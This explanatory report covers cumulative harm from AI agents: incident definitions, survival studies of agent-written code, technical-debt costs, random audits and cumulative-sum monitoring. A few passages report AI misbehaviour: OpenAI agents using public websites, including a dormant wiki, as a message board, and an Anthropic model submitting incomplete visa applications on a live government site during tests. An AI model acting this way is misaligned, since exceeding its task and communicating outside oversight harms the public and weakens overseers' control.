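The broadest definition of an AI incident is in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. It covers "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems directly or indirectly harms health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. If the harm is only potential, the OECD calls the event a hazard.

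The phrase "circumstance or series of events" could describe a thousand faulty edits. The type of harm is a bigger obstacle, because wrong telephone numbers or tangled code may take up a lot of a company's staff time, but it isn't clear that either counts as harm to property. There is also a practical obstacle, since the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor draws on publicly available sources, according to *Name it to tame it*, and nobody has an occasion to publish anything about a database that gets slightly worse every day.

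The European Union's AI Act has a narrower category, the "serious incident". It is an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

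The Act doesn't define "incident". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes it as an unplanned deviation in performance, and gives "significant drops in accuracy" as an example of an incident or malfunction. The accuracy of the agent in the customer database never drops. It gets 99.5% of its edits right on the first day and on day 250, while the database gets worse as errors accumulate. The draft also counts it as a malfunction when a system falls short of the performance stated in its technical documentation, but the agent would meet that standard if its documentation stated 99.5% accuracy.

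Even if the agent did malfunction, the harm would probably be too small to count as serious. The draft suggests treating damage to property as serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose and the loss exceeds 5% of the purchase price. It treats lost or corrupted records as irreversible damage only if they are essential, such as patient data, and nobody can reliably restore them. A hospital whose records decayed until it could no longer operate might qualify, but by then the slow harm would have caused an obvious crisis.

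A provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or sooner in some cases, such as a death. Slow harm often has no clear date of awareness. The sales staff notice the decay of the customer database at different times, so no single day clearly starts the deadline.

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) argue in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* that the draft assumes single failures by single systems, and they want it to cover cumulative harm explicitly. One of their examples, from Germany's fuel market, is close to accruing harm. Pricing programs reacted to one another, and prices rose without any agreement to raise them. Others fit less well, such as the "Flash Crash" of 2010, where the harm was cumulative but easy to date because many automated trades added up to a collapse within minutes.

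The draft does allow for patterns in one area, fundamental rights. Its examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender, and an identification system that frequently misidentifies people of certain ethnic backgrounds. An authority would have to recognise these harms from many decisions taken together rather than from one decisive error, as it would with a slow harm. But the draft sets a high bar here too, since the infringement must interfere significantly with people's rights on a large scale. The European Commission says this bar keeps authorities from receiving reports that require no action. That is a fair point, because a register of every wrong telephone number would not be useful.

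The reporting duty also covers only high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment or credit scoring, so an agent that tidies sales contacts would normally fall outside it. The duty does not apply yet. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, it starts on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty, which already applies. OpenAI's agents recently used several public websites, including a dormant German-language wiki, as a message board. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) concludes that the episode probably matched none of the Act's four types of harm, but OpenAI still filed a serious incident report. Hennis, who writes for a company that sells compliance training, notes in *OpenAI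 Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (2026) that the voluntary Code of Practice for these developers also refers to "near misses", a term missing from the Act. Including near misses would catch less serious events but do little for slow harm, because a near miss still happens on a particular occasion.

In a similar move, three US federal agencies published voluntary practices on 16 October 2026 for incidents during the training and testing of advanced AI. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* explains that these define a "control incident" as a significant action that a highly capable agent takes without instruction and that breaches the limits of its task or of human oversight. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes one of the cases that prompted such rules, in which an Anthropic model submitted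 20 incomplete visa applications on a live government website during tests. The customer database agent does nothing like this, because every edit it makes is part of its job and within its permissions.

Research that relies on registers will have the same gap. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, used reports from the AI Incident Database to identify six ways AI causes harm. Such a study can reveal a lot about reported failures, but it can't show how common slow harm is, because few people will have reported it.

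Routine monitoring suits slow harm better than incident reporting because it doesn't have to wait for an incident. Spain's AI regulator, AESIA, has published separate guides to reporting serious incidents and to monitoring systems once they are on the market. According to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides*, the monitoring guide covers regular accuracy tests and automatic alerts when an indicator changes. In the customer database, monitoring would catch the harm only if it tracked the right indicator. A monthly test of the agent would show the same 0.5% error rate every time, while a monthly count of wrong records would show the total rising towards 500.

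## What did survival studies of agent-written code find?

Version-control software records who changed each line of a program and when, so researchers can apply survival analysis to agents' code without choosing a threshold. They measure the time from when a project accepts a line until someone first changes or deletes it.

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) used this method to test whether agents' code is "disposable", meaning that projects accept it quickly and soon rewrite it. The code-analysis company GitClear had raised this concern by reporting that, as AI assistants spread, programmers revised more code within two weeks of writing it. The study covered 215 open-source projects and 2,794 *pull requests*, which are proposed changes that a project reviews before merging them into its code. Agents made 1,467 of these and people made 1,327. Together they added 648,959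 lines, not counting third-party code and files generated by software. The projects had merged all the requests by the start of August 2025, and the study followed the lines until the end of that year.

With each pull request weighted equally, 28.0% of the agents' code and 34.5% of the human code changed. Agent lines changed at a rate about 17% lower than human lines in the same project (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93). With each line weighted equally, the hazard ratio was 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.20). This interval includes 1, so the difference could be due to chance.

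The weighting matters because a few pull requests are very large. One request accounts for 41.6% of the lines by Devin, an agent that takes on whole tasks on its own. When each request counts equally, 38.0% of Devin's code changed, but the figure falls to 23.6% when each line counts equally. Both figures are valid, since the first describes a typical request and the second a typical line.

The hazard ratio also fell over time, from 1.01 in the first two weeks to 0.85 from then until day 90 and 0.65 afterwards. The agents' late advantage may partly reflect when projects merged the code. Most of the agents in the study work under a developer's supervision, and the median merge date for their requests was 18 June 2025, compared with 9 April for human requests. When the researchers compared only code from the same project and month, the ratio for supervised agents was 0.96, with a wide interval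 of 0.74 to 1.24. The study is therefore good evidence that projects do not quickly discard agents' code, but weaker evidence that this code lasts longer than human code. It also covers only code that passed review.

### A change can be good or bad news

Rahman and colleagues call a modification a neutral event, because programmers change code to add features or adapt it to new conditions as well as to fix defects. They caution that survival doesn't imply quality. A line may last because it works, because nobody has found its defect yet, or because it sits in a part of the program that rarely changes. Location seems to matter a good deal. A file's size and recent history were better predictors of whether it would change than the words in its code, scoring 0.78 compared with 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

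Programmers may leave a line alone because the code around it is too tangled to change safely. More lines would then survive because the code had become harder to work with, which is itself a harm that builds up slowly.

This could easily happen with the customer database. Suppose a study follows each of the agent's entries until a person first changes it. At one company, people replace 1% of the wrong entries each day, and also 0.01% of the correct ones, because customers move or change jobs. At a second company, people replace only 0.5% of the wrong entries each day. At a third, the agent makes twice as many errors as at the first.

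| | Changes per million new entries per day | Hazard ratio | Wrong records in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| First company | 150 | 1 (reference) | 500 |
| Half the repair rate | 125 | 0.83 | 1,000 |
| Twice the errors | 199 | 1.33 | 1,000 |

The second and third databases end up equally bad, but the second agent's entries seem to last longer than the first agent's, and the third's seem shorter-lived. These numbers are invented, so they aren't evidence that neglect explains the 0.83 in the real study, but they show that a ratio of 0.83 is compatible with twice as much accumulated harm.

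### One commit, 128 changed lines

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, a November 2026 reanalysis by Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, shows how cosmetic edits inflate the number of modifications. To match the project's style rules, a single commit in the open-source project lingo.dev changed 128 lines that Devin had written. Only 17 of these changes affected the structure of the code, and the rest altered names, values or formatting.

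The same commit illustrates *clustering*, which occurs when observations share a cause. Someone made one decision to restyle the code, but a line-by-line analysis records 128 events. Without that decision, all 128 lines would have survived the day. Treating the events as independent counts one decision as 128 separate pieces of evidence.

The effect on a study's apparent precision can be large. If the modifications are independent, the standard error (the typical chance error) of the logarithm of a hazard ratio is roughly

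SE ≈ √(1/a + 1/h)

where *a* and *h* are the numbers of modifications to agent and human code. Suppose ten commits each change 128 agent lines, another ten each change 128 human lines, and the estimated hazard ratio is 1.25.

| What counts as one event | Events per group | Standard error | 95% interval for the hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A changed line | 1,280 | 0.040 | 1.16 to 1.35 |
| A commit | 10 | 0.447 | 0.52 to 3.00 |

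Judging by the first interval, agent code clearly changes sooner than human code, but the standard error in the first row is too small by a factor of √128, or about 11. The second interval is so wide that agent code might change anywhere from half as fast as human code to three times as fast.

Analysts can correct for this by *clustering* the standard errors, which accounts for the fact that lines in the same group tend to survive or be removed together. Clustering by project is safer than clustering by pull request, because one clean-up can affect code from many requests. In the reanalysis, clustering by project raised the standard error for Devin's lines from 0.008 to 0.38, so the comparison of 466,390 lines was only about as precise as one with 200 independent lines.

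Ordinary code has the same problem. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (Gurov, 2026) studied 120 projects written in the programming language TypeScript. Among lines that were added in the same commit and later removed, two thirds were removed together. The paper also estimated how 15 features of a line affect its removal, and nine of the effects looked statistically significant only when the analysis treated lines as independent.

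### Nine choices and 88 analyses

In their reanalysis, Rahman and colleagues examined nine choices that researchers make when they measure code survival:

- how to follow a line through later versions
- which files to include
- whether to count lines, blocks of lines or pull requests
- what counts as a modification
- how to infer the purpose of a modification
- whether to compare code across all projects or only within the same project
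- how to calculate uncertainty
- how long to follow the code
- how to identify who changed it.

They combined the options for tracking, files, units, modifications and scope into 88 analyses, called *specifications*. For each group of agents, 22 specifications compared code across projects and 22 compared it within projects. The table shows the number of specifications in which agent code lasted longer than human code, did not differ significantly from it, or changed sooner.

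| Agents and comparison | Lines treated as independent: longer / no difference / sooner | Errors clustered by project: longer / no difference / sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Devin, across projects | 5 / 2 / 15 | 1 / 18 / 3 |
| Devin, within projects | 11 / 4 / 7 | 0 / 22 / 0 |
| Supervised agents, across projects | 21 / 0 / 1 | 13 / 9 / 0 |
| Supervised agents, within projects | 21 / 0 / 1 | 11 / 10 / 1 |

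A researcher who treated lines of code as independent would probably report that Devin's code changes sooner than human code. Clustering by project reduces the number of specifications that support this from 15 to 3. When the researchers randomly reassigned the labels "agent" and "human" among the pull requests 500 times, three or more specifications often supported the same conclusion by chance.

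Only 31 projects contained both Devin's code and human code, so the comparison within projects could reliably detect only a very large difference in how long the code lasted, with a hazard ratio below 0.32 or above 3.13. It therefore doesn't show that Devin's code lasts as long as human code.

One enormous pull request also made Devin's results unstable, because only 4.8% of the lines in it later changed. With each line weighted equally, Devin's hazard ratio across projects was 0.90 with that request and 1.42 without it. Counting blocks of consecutive lines instead of single lines gave a ratio of 1.56, one of the few differences that remained significant after clustering.

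The results for supervised agents were more consistent. Their estimated hazard ratio was below 1 in 42 of 44 specifications, and the number of specifications that found their code lasted longer was higher than random labels would explain. The specification that found the opposite used a method that tracks lines by their position in the file. A manual check found that only 36% of the modifications this method reported were real, because inserting a line near the top of a file moves all the lines below it. Most of the supervised agents' advantage came from GitHub Copilot, so it may not apply to the others.

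Even a stable average is a poor guide to how a particular company's code will fare. In one project, 17.2% of the supervised agents' lines and 93.2% of the human lines changed. In another, 73.3% of the supervised agents' lines and 1.3% of the human lines changed, although the 73.3% is based on only 30 lines.

### When is a line gone?

A survival study must also decide whether a line that moves to another file still counts as alive. Gurov found that the median line lasts 1.3 years if moved and rewritten lines count as dead, and 3.0 years if they count as alive until someone deletes their last version. The difference is large because 8.3 million lines that seemed to disappear had moved or changed, compared with 11.0 million that did disappear. The true median may be somewhat shorter than 3.0 years, since Gurov's matching program missed about a quarter of the real deletions in his checks. His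 data cover TypeScript code in general, so they show how the counting method affects the result but not how long agent-written code lasts.

Lines of code also disappear for different reasons. About a quarter of the lines in Gurov's data disappeared with their whole file or in an edit that deleted more than 20 lines of it, and about a fifth disappeared in small local edits. A company that drops a product may delete thousands of good lines, whereas people usually make a small edit because of the lines themselves.

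Gurov tested this difference by trying to predict which lines in a project would be removed or revised first. He scored the predictions by *concordance*, the share of pairs of lines that a model puts in the right order. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. His models scored about 0.55 for removal and 0.71 for local revision. When he counted every kind of change as the same event, the score was only about 0.56, and from that alone he could easily have concluded that changes to a line are almost unpredictable.

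In Rahman and colleagues' reanalysis, 25.0% of human lines and 20.1% of supervised agents' lines changed when every line counted equally. But deletions of whole files made up 27.8% of the changes to human lines and only 15.5% of those to supervised agents' lines. Without these deletions, the shares of lines changed would be about 18.1% and 17.0%, so most of the gap comes from deleted files, which may have little to do with the quality of their code. This rough calculation pools all the projects, so a few large deletions could strongly affect it.

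Gurov recommends analysing removal and revision separately, as *competing risks*, so that a removed line is censored in the analysis of revision and vice versa. He reviewed 22 published studies of how long parts of programs last and found that 20 used a single event for every kind of ending, and none clustered its errors. He counts using a single event as a fault only when it doesn't fit the study's question. Treating any modification as the end is reasonable in a study of how long agents' code stays as written.

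### Do agents' lines need more fixes?

A defect fix is more informative than a neutral modification because it suggests that something was wrong with the code. According to Rahman and colleagues, Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed lines of code in 182 projects for a year and found that agent and human lines survived at similar rates (hazard ratio 1.11, not significant). However, agent lines received corrective changes at 1.49 times the human rate, a difference that an analysis of all modifications together would have missed.

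The result depends on correctly identifying the purpose of each change. Xia and Miller mainly applied keyword rules to the commit messages, and used a language model for ambiguous cases. Keyword rules can misclassify changes. The title of the commit that restyled 128 of Devin's lines begins with "fix:", so these rules count it as a defect fix. In the original study, Rahman and colleagues found that a search for "auth", meant to detect security work, also matched "Co-authored-by", which agents add to their commits. This raised the apparent share of preventive work on agent code from 3.9% to 29.7%.

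In the reanalysis, Rahman and colleagues applied an approximation of Xia and Miller's design to their own data. The overall hazard ratio was 0.92 and did not differ significantly from 1, which agrees with the original finding of no clear difference. For corrective changes, the direction of the result depended on the classifier. The ratio was 0.68 when keyword rules were applied first and 1.37 when language models chose the labels, but neither differed significantly from 1.

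This leaves Xia and Miller's finding unconfirmed but doesn't refute it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with human judgement, their rules scored 0.94 on 100 commits, while the keyword rules in the reanalysis scored 0.38. The language models scored about 0.7, roughly the level at which two people agreed with each other, and gave a result closer to Xia and Miller's.

Rahman and colleagues also estimated what share of the commits that changed each group's code were fixes. After correcting for mistakes by the language models that classified the commits, they found a share of about 24% for supervised agents, for Devin and for people. But equal shares don't prove that the code is equally good. If programmers avoid changing a tangled function, there are no commits to classify, so the share doesn't reflect that function's problems.

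### Who changes the code, and what it costs

The reanalysis is clearer about who maintains agents' code. People made 87.7% of the commits that first changed an agent's lines. When an agent made the change, it was nearly always the one that had written the code. Devin typically returned to its code within three days, often to continue the original task, whereas Copilot typically returned after six weeks, usually for unrelated work.

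Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) found that agents made most of the follow-up fixes to their own pull requests. This seems to contradict the reanalysis, but their study counted only verified fixes within 30 days, while the reanalysis counted every kind of change. Within 30 days, agents made 25.5% of all follow-up pull requests for Devin's code and 13.3% for supervised agents' code. Agents may therefore do much of the early repair while people do most of the later work.

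These studies can show how long code stays as written and who changes it, but they don't measure how much work each change takes, so they can't show how much technical debt a codebase carries. A commit counts as one commit whether it took ten minutes or three days. The extra work caused by debt may also go into new code elsewhere, which doesn't affect how long the agent's lines survive.

Technical debt can even increase measured survival. Suppose an agent copies the same tax calculation into 12 parts of a billing program. The tax rate changes, and a programmer updates ten of the copies but overlooks two. The analysis records the ten corrected copies as modified and the two wrong ones as survivors.

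## How can the amount of accumulated harm be measured and watched?

Survival times don't show how much harm a system contains, so the owner has to measure the accumulated harm directly. In a database, this means checking records against the facts. In code, it means measuring how much extra work the shortcomings cause.

### Auditing a random sample of records

A company with 100,000 customer records can estimate how many wrong records have accumulated by having staff check a random sample of 1,000 with the customers. If 5 are wrong, the best estimate is that 0.5% of the database, or 500 records, is wrong. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.16% to 1.16%, or 160 to 1,160 records.

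On day 250, this would be precise enough to rule out the 1,250 wrong records expected without any repair, and the 5,591 expected if faults cause more faults. It wouldn't be precise enough to judge a safeguard that halves the inflow and so reduces the expected stock on that day from 459 to 229. If staff audited 1,000 records from a database with the safeguard and 1,000 from one without it, the protected database would look no better in about a quarter of comparisons. They would have to audit about 10,000 records from each to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

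The precision of an estimated error rate depends mainly on how many wrong records the sample contains, so measuring rare errors requires large samples. If an audit of 4,000 records finds 20 wrong ones, the confidence interval for the error rate runs from 0.31% to 0.77%.

The sample must be random, no matter who or what raised the suspicion that something was wrong. Suppose staff check 200 records that customers complained about and find 80 wrong. That 40% is not a usable estimate of the error rate in the other 99,800 records. If a random 1,000 of those contain 4 wrong ones, that suggests about 399 errors among the 99,800, so the estimate for the whole database is 80 + 399 = 479. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes how England's healthcare regulator combined the two approaches by inspecting the health service organisations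 that seemed most at risk and a random selection of the others.

Auditors also make mistakes, and these matter more when errors are rare. Suppose auditors recognise 80% of wrong records but also reject 0.2% of correct ones. If about 100,000 records included 500 wrong ones, the auditors would report an error rate of about 0.6%, and a third of the records they rejected would be correct. If the number of wrong records halved to 250, the reported rate would fall by only a third, to about 0.4%. Checking every rejected record a second time would correct most of the false rejections and takes little work, because an audit of 1,000 records produces only about six rejections. Finding out how many errors the auditors miss takes more work. One way is to add records with known faults to the audit.

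### What it would cost to repair the code

Programmers measure technical debt in time or money. SonarQube, a widely used program that checks code against a set of rules, estimates the principal, or the total time needed for repairs, by giving each rule violation a repair time and adding these up. According to *Long-Term Evaluation of Technical Debt in Open-Source Software* (2020), the repair time usually either stays constant or rises with the size of the problem. One rule about complexity allows 5 minutes plus 1 minute for each point above a limit, so a function 12 points over the limit counts as 17 minutes.

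SonarQube also calculates a debt ratio by dividing the total repair time by the time needed to write the program, which it estimates at 30 minutes per line. An agent that used twice as many lines for the same job, without breaking more rules, would halve the ratio, so it is a poor measure for agents that write too much code.

The estimated repair times are unreliable. *On the diffuseness of technical debt items and accuracy of remediation time* (Baldassarre, Lenarduzzi and colleagues, 2020) compared them with the times logged by 81 final-year students who fixed 3,636 violations in 21 open-source Java projects. In most projects, no more than a quarter of the estimates came within 25% of the actual time, and most estimates were too high. In another study, by Lenarduzzi, Mandić and Katin, 185 junior developers never needed more than half the estimated time.

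The size of the error varied a lot between projects, and in 6 of the 21 the estimates weren't too high on average, so it is risky to compare the estimated debt of two projects. The trend within a codebase would still be correct if every estimate were too high by the same factor. The students also chose which violations to fix, and their logged time didn't include running the tests, so the true repair time may be closer to the estimates than the logged time is.

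Even an accurate estimate of the principal, the work needed to fix the debt, would not show how much extra work the debt causes while it remains. Baldassarre and colleagues cite earlier research in which the amount of debt SonarQube estimated seemed to have little effect on how long it took to add functions or fix bugs. *A Practical Guide to Establishing Technical Debt Management (TDM Guide for Practitioners)* (2026) points out that debt in code nobody will change again causes no problem. Such code can have a large principal but no interest.

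### Making the same change to old and new code

The most direct way to measure interest is to make the same change to different versions of a program and compare the costs:

1. Choose a typical change, such as adding a new currency to the invoices.
2. Give it to programmers or agents who don't know the code. Some start from the January version and others from the June version.
3. Repeat this several times for each version and record the hours or computing costs and the failed tests.
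4. Include a June version that someone has cleaned up without changing what it does.

The cleaned-up version is the baseline because a program usually grows between January and June, and a larger program takes longer to change even if the code is good. Suppose the change takes an average of 2 hours in the January version, 3 hours in the June version and 2.2 hours in the cleaned-up one. The interest is then 0.8 hours per change, and the other 0.2 hours of the increase are due to growth. With ten such changes a month, the interest comes to 8 hours a month, so a clean-up that took 40 hours saves that much time in five months.

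Unlike a comparison of SlopCodeBench's checkpoints, this test uses the same change each time and doesn't depend on measures such as erosion and verbosity.

When nobody can run such a test, researchers can compare how much effort similar work takes on many existing programs. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) had the same team of five agents review and fix 465 pull requests that other agents had written. They compared the number of tokens the team used with the code's CodeHealth, a commercial quality score from 1 to 10. For the same number of changed lines, each extra point was associated with 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens, depending on the language model. Typical healthy code scores 6.9 points higher than typical unhealthy code, a difference associated with 22% to 35% fewer tokens.

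The extra cost came mainly from reviewing, where agents took more turns on unhealthy code without making more comments, but the association disappeared when the researchers adjusted for file size. They think unhealthy code costs more partly because its files are long, but long files might be expensive whatever their quality. Having agents make the same change to the original code and to a cleaned-up version would distinguish the two explanations. One of the researchers works for CodeScene, the company that sells the score.

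### What an outdated instruction costs

*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) measured interest with an experiment of this kind. Many projects contain an instruction file that coding agents load at the start of every session. If someone moves a folder but doesn't update the file, every later agent receives a wrong instruction. The principal is the work of correcting one line, and the interest is the extra work in each session that uses the wrong line.

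The researchers took three outdated instructions from active open-source projects: a command for running tests, the location of some code, and a procedure for adding a component. Two Claude models fixed 22 planted bugs with the instruction outdated, corrected or deleted, and everything else unchanged. Five to seven repeats gave 732 runs in total. The table shows the typical number of tool calls (operations such as searching, reading or running a command).

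| Outdated instruction | Runs that used the old path | Sonnet 5.5's calls: outdated / corrected / deleted | Haiku 5.5's calls: outdated / corrected / deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 7.8 / 5.8 / 7.8 | 16.0 / 18.2 / 14.0 |
| Code location | 0 of 84 | 5.3 / 5.5 / 5.3 | 7.5 / 7.3 / 7.7 |
| Procedure | 55 of 80 | 7.9 / 6.8 / 7.8 | 12.4 / 11.2 / 10.5 |

The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, so checking only whether it was fixed would have missed the extra work. The clearest increase was in Sonnet's runs, where it made two more calls, about a third more, with the outdated test command than with the corrected one. Even this result is tentative, because it was exploratory and not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Haiku's number of calls varied too much to show a difference in either direction. The outdated code location had no effect, possibly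 because none of the tasks required it.

Deleting the test command didn't help Sonnet, because it then had to work out how to run the tests. Correcting the line did help, but no agent corrected it. Agents used an old path in 133 runs, but they mentioned the problem in their final report in only 21 of those runs and never proposed a correction. They had only been asked to fix a bug, so they might have repaired the file if asked. Without such a request, the next session starts with the same fault.

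Two wasted calls matter little in one session, but if 20 sessions a day used the line and nobody corrected it, they would waste 10,000 calls in 250 days. We can't tell from the experiment how realistic this is, because the researchers didn't measure how often ordinary tasks need an outdated line. Such lines seem to be common, though. Mehtiyev and colleagues cite a study by Treude and Baltes that flagged possibly outdated references in the instruction files of 23% of 356 projects.

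*Modeling Agentic Technical Debt and Stochastic Tax* (2026) treats the technical debt around an agent as an amount that persists over time. It lists signs of this debt that a team can count, such as conflicting instructions, outdated memories and undocumented connections to other software. These signs help a team find the debt, but estimating its cost would still require an experiment.

### Adding up harm over time

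A wrong record that someone corrects the next day usually does less damage than one that stays wrong for a year. The *burden* takes this into account by adding up the stock over time. If B is the burden after T days, then

B(T) = ∫₀ᵀ N(t) dt

This is the area under the curve of the stock. One record that is wrong for ten days adds ten wrong-record-days, and so do ten records that are wrong for one day each. For the customer database with 5 errors a day and 1% daily repair, the burden after 250 days is

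B(250) = 500 × [250 − 100(1 − e^(−2.5))] ≈ 79,100 wrong-record-days

That is equivalent to having 316 wrong records on each of the 250 days. If the company's staff use each record once every 50 days on average, they will have used a wrong record about 1,580 times.

If a safeguard halves the inflow, the stock is half as large every day, so the burden also halves, to about 39,600. The burden halves whatever the length of the study, whereas using thresholds of 200, 300 and 600 wrong records led to three different results for the same safeguard.

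The burden also distinguishes cases that look the same if only the first threshold crossing is recorded. A database with 3.9 errors a day and no repair has a burden of about 121,900 wrong-record-days after 250 days, instead of 79,100. Correcting 100 extra records on day 60 lowers the burden by about 8,500.

The owner can estimate the burden from audits every 50 days by drawing straight lines between the results and calculating the area underneath. If each audit gave the exact stock, the estimate would be about 78,100, which is 1% too low. With 1,000 records per audit, chance would typically move the estimate by about 24%, compared with 47% for the stock on day 250, because the burden estimate uses all five audits.

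When a safeguard speeds up repair instead of reducing errors, how much it lowers the burden depends on the length of the study. Doubling the repair rate to 2% lowers the burden by 37% over 250 days but by 47% over 1,000 days, because faster repair has a larger effect once more wrong records have built up. The burden also counts all wrong records equally. If some matter much more than others, the owner can weight each one by how often staff use it or by how serious a mistake would be.

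### Watching for a change with a cumulative sum chart

An audit every 50 days is too infrequent to show promptly that an agent has started making more mistakes. The statistician E. S. Page introduced a faster method in 1954, the *cumulative sum chart*, or CUSUM. It adds up small pieces of evidence until there is enough to suggest that the failure rate has changed. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000) describes CUSUM as a common tool in industry that doctors later adopted for surgery.

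Suppose staff audit a random 200 of the agent's 1,000 edits each day. At the usual error rate of 0.5%, they expect to find 1 error a day. The owner wants to know if the rate doubles to 1%, which would raise the expected number to 2.

1. Calculate a reference value between the two. For counts that follow a Poisson distribution, it is k = (2 − 1)/ln(2/1) = 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44.
2. Start the sum S at 0.
3. Each day, add the number of errors found and subtract 1.44. If the result is negative, set it to 0. For x errors on day t, this is Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 1.44).
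4. Raise an alarm when the sum reaches 5.

When the sum reaches the limit of 5, the errors found since it was last at 0 are 2⁵ = 32 times as probable if the rate has doubled as if it hasn't. The next table shows a week of invented results.

| Day | Errors found | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 4 | 4.24 |
| 6 | 1 | 3.80 |
| 7 | 3 | 5.36 (alarm) |

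No day looks alarming on its own, but 15 errors in a week are about twice the expected number. Setting negative sums to zero keeps a good period from delaying a later alarm. *Severe head injury in children*, a study of intensive care units, used the same rule for this reason. Without the rule, an agent that made no errors for 20 days would have a sum of about −29, and if its error rate later doubled, the alarm would take about two months to trigger.

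After the error rate doubles to 2 a day, the sum rises by an average of 2 − 1.44 = 0.56 a day, so it reaches 5 in about 9 days. A simpler rule would raise an alarm on any day with 5 or more errors. At the doubled rate, the chance of this is 5.3% a day, so the alarm takes about 19 days.

The two rules are comparable only if they give false alarms equally often, because accepting more false alarms lets any rule react faster. In this example, the false-alarm rates are close. The table shows the average number of days until an alarm, assuming independent errors and a sum that starts at 0.

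| Errors expected in each day's audit | Cumulative sum chart | 5 or more errors in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change, so the alarm is false) | 247 | 273 |
| 1.5 | 23 | 54 |
| 2 | 9 | 19 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 |

Raising the chart's limit slightly to match the simpler rule's false-alarm rate would delay a real alarm by less than half a day, so the chart would keep its advantage. That advantage is greatest for small increases. After a doubling, an alarm ten days sooner prevents about 50 additional wrong records. The simpler rule does just as well for a sudden large jump.

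If false alarms are 247 days apart on average, the chance of at least one in the first 247 days is about 63%. With 100 agents, each on its own chart, there would be a false alarm about every two and a half days. Spiegelhalter and colleagues discuss this problem for a regulator that monitored more than 200,000 indicators of excess deaths. One solution is to raise the limit. Each additional point roughly halves the number of false alarms but delays a real alarm by about 1.8 days. With a limit of 10, 100 agents would produce a false alarm about every 80 days, but it would take about 18 days to detect a doubling.

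This chart tracks only new errors, so the owner also needs separate audits of the whole database to know how many have accumulated.

Harder work can also raise the error rate. If the agent starts copying addresses from handwritten forms, it may make twice as many mistakes without having got worse. Surgeons have the same problem when they treat sicker patients, so Steiner and colleagues adjusted the chart for each patient's risk. An owner could similarly compare the agent's errors with the number expected for that day's mix of tasks. This is a fairer way to judge the agent, but the unadjusted count is still useful because the customers have wrong addresses either way.

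### Would such methods have caught past failures?

*Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applied a close relative of the cumulative sum chart to two British medical scandals. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, too many babies died after heart surgery. Harold Shipman, a family doctor, murdered many of his patients over years. Each death had a dated record, but the excess became visible only when someone added up the deaths and compared the total with an expected number.

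For Bristol, where the data ran from 1984 to 1995, the method could have raised an alarm once a national register of heart surgery for 1991 was available. For Shipman, the alarm could have come in 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and which doctors the researchers compared him with. The researchers also applied the method to a team of heart surgeons in London and found no significant deviation from expected results.

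These analyses were retrospective, and the researchers already knew which doctor and hospital to examine. A regulator monitoring every doctor in the country would have needed a higher threshold for alarms to avoid many false ones, so the real alarms would probably have come later. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* was a broader test, covering 23,020 heart operations at hospitals in Massachusetts. A similar method flagged unusually high mortality six times at three hospitals, and the state's own reports did so five times at two hospitals.

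### When the reference point is wrong

The twelve years between Shipman's two possible alarms show how much the timing of an alarm depends on the comparison used. A common mistake with agents would be to compare their current error rate with a recent average. Suppose the rate rises by 0.5% a day. It doubles in about 139 days, but each day it is only about 8% above the average of the previous 30 days. The average rises along with the error rate, so the gap never becomes large enough to cause alarm.

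A fixed reference avoids this, but it must be based on enough data. Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe targets for reducing infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics, in English hospitals. The government based each target on a single year. Taunton and Somerset had 37 cases in one year and, apparently by luck, only 23 in the next, which became its baseline. In the next three years it had 40, 41 and 38 cases, missing its target each time. Spiegelhalter and colleagues recommend basing such targets on several periods.

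The same could happen with the customer database. If the owner sets the reference from the first ten days of audits, staff will find 10 errors on average in that time, but there is a 13% chance that they will find 6 or fewer. If they find 6, the chart's reference will be 0.6 errors a day, and it will typically give an alarm within about a month even though the agent hasn't changed.

A fixed reference can also become outdated when the agent's tasks change. The owner then has to set a new one, but should keep the old one and report comparisons against both. Otherwise, a series of small, reasonable updates could hide gradual change, as a moving average can.

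The auditors' standards may drift too. Staff who work with a slowly worsening database may start to accept abbreviations they would once have called errors. To detect this, the owner can mix some records from the first audit into every later audit and see whether staff still judge them the same way.

### When the measure no longer reflects the harm

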